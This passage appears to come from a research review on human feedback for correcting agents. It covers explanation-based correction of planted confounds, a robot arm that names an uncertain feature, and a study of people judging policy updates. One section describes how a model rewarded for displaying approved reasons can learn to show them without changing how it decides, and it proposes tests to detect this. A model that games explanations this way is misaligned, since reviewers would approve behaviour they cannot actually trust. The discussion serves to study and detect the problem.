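| Task | No feedback | Gradients | Saliency maps | LIME | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
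| Route planning | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

These tasks have planted confounds or missing features, so they directly test whether a reviewer can correct these problems. In WaterWorld, for example, the water is always in the same place in the training data, so a model can learn to avoid the place instead of the water. Adding more recordings of the same kind eventually stopped helping, but feedback on explanations brought most of the rewards close to the best possible.

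DogWalk is the exception, because feedback on saliency maps there led to much worse results than no feedback at all. The maps show only the size of each gradient, not its sign. A reward of −1 for coming close to a dog produces the same map as a reward of +1, so a tester who approves the map may be approving a car that drives towards dogs. Giving the exact saliency map instead of choosing between two led to the same result of −15.6, so the problem is the missing sign.

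No people took part in these tests. The features also had names anyone could understand, such as water or dogs. A person would find it much harder to compare two sets of attributions if the reward depended on thousands of pixels.

### A robot that names an uncertain feature

Merker and colleagues give the reviewer less to inspect, because their coffee-carrying robot names only the feature that the demonstrations left unclear. The program finds it by looking for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If the cup always stays within 3 degrees of upright but passes the laptop at distances from 10 to 60 centimetres, the person was probably paying attention to the tilt but not the distance. Simulated demonstrations show how much each feature varies when a demonstrator pays attention to it and when they do not.

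The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove features that most people would consider irrelevant, so that the robot would not ask about them. When the program learns from people's demonstrations in reply, it gives more weight to the feature the robot named and less to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

A feature can also vary little without the person controlling it. If the laptop happened to stand in a corner, far from every path, the distance might hardly vary, and the program could wrongly infer that the person had controlled it. The method therefore works better for careless demonstrations than for a confound that never changes in the data.

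Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. Each of them taught it under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

- The robot asked for demonstrations without saying why.
- It first carried out the movement it had learned, so that the person could see what was wrong.
- It named the feature it was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants taught two features, the distance to a person and the distance to a laptop, with three demonstrations for each. The researchers had told them all four aims of the task beforehand. The table shows the change in reward as a share of the range from the worst to the best path in the test set. Workload is a score from a standard questionnaire, with lower scores meaning less effort.

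| Request | Change in reward | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Robot shows its movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Robot names the feature | 0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Of the three requests, only the request to name the feature improved the reward on average. The difference from the other two was statistically significant, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

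The improvement also depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weights, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, about the same as the other requests. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The demonstrations themselves may therefore have improved little. The main benefit of naming the feature is that it indicates what the person was probably attending to, which can't be safely assumed after an open request.

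When the robot named a feature, most people reported concentrating on it, and they controlled the other features less carefully, which the weights account for. People who had only watched the robot move often misidentified the problem. But the robot always named the right feature in this study. If it had named the wrong one, it would have drawn people's attention away from the real gap, and the program would have given more weight to the wrong part of their demonstrations.

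### Approved reasons that the model does not use

Another risk of retraining on corrections is that a model rewarded for displaying the reasons a reviewer approves may learn to display them without changing how it decides. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever change lowers the loss most easily. Dembinsky and colleagues saw something close to this in tests on classifiers, where a combined penalty moved the attributions onto the clothing more than it changed what the model relied on.

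A concept-based agent could have the same problem in a less visible form. Suppose a developer deletes the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent's list of concepts, but a neural network still estimates the ball's position from the whole screen. The network could learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle when the ball flickers. The decision tree would then show that the agent follows the ball, and a reviewer would approve it, but the agent would still fail when the opponent's paddle is hidden. A detector that finds each object separately would make this less likely.

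A developer could find the problem by hiding the opponent again, but not by looking at the tree again. After every correction, a developer should therefore repeat a test that changes the feature itself and was not used in training. Such tests take more work than displaying an explanation, because someone has to build a simulator in which the opponent can disappear while the game goes on. A developer may not be able to run them at all on a public road.

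### Judging whether the correction helped

People tend to assume that their feedback has improved an agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 online participants and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each move.

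In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any action they disagreed with. The program then chose whichever of a few previously trained policies matched most of the corrections so far. Such an update can easily make the agent behave worse on other boards. If the board where the person gives feedback has no lava near the balls, a policy that heads straight for the balls may match every correction and then walk through lava elsewhere.

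The researchers told all participants that updates could make the agent worse. One group received each update without seeing its effects. In that group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average score over 18 boards. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where their scores differed most.

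When an update had lowered the average score, people who saw the feedback board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Their agents also scored higher, averaging 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the group that saw the random board and 8.11 for the group that saw no comparison. The feedback board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board alone. When it had, people who saw the feedback board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the largest difference.

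Finding the board with the largest difference required the true scoring rule, which a developer usually lacks when an agent is learning from human feedback. The developer could instead find situations in which the two policies act most differently and let the person judge which is better. A single striking case can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 points on the last, it is better overall, but the comparison will show only the loss. Showing several contrasting boards would give a fairer picture but would take more of the person's time.

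A developer who relied on participants' ratings would have chosen the wrong display. Overall satisfaction was about the same in all three groups that saw a comparison, and people who saw the feedback board gave the highest ratings for how well the display showed the effect of their feedback. They could see the agent follow their corrections on that board, but couldn't see that the corrections had made its behavior worse on other boards.
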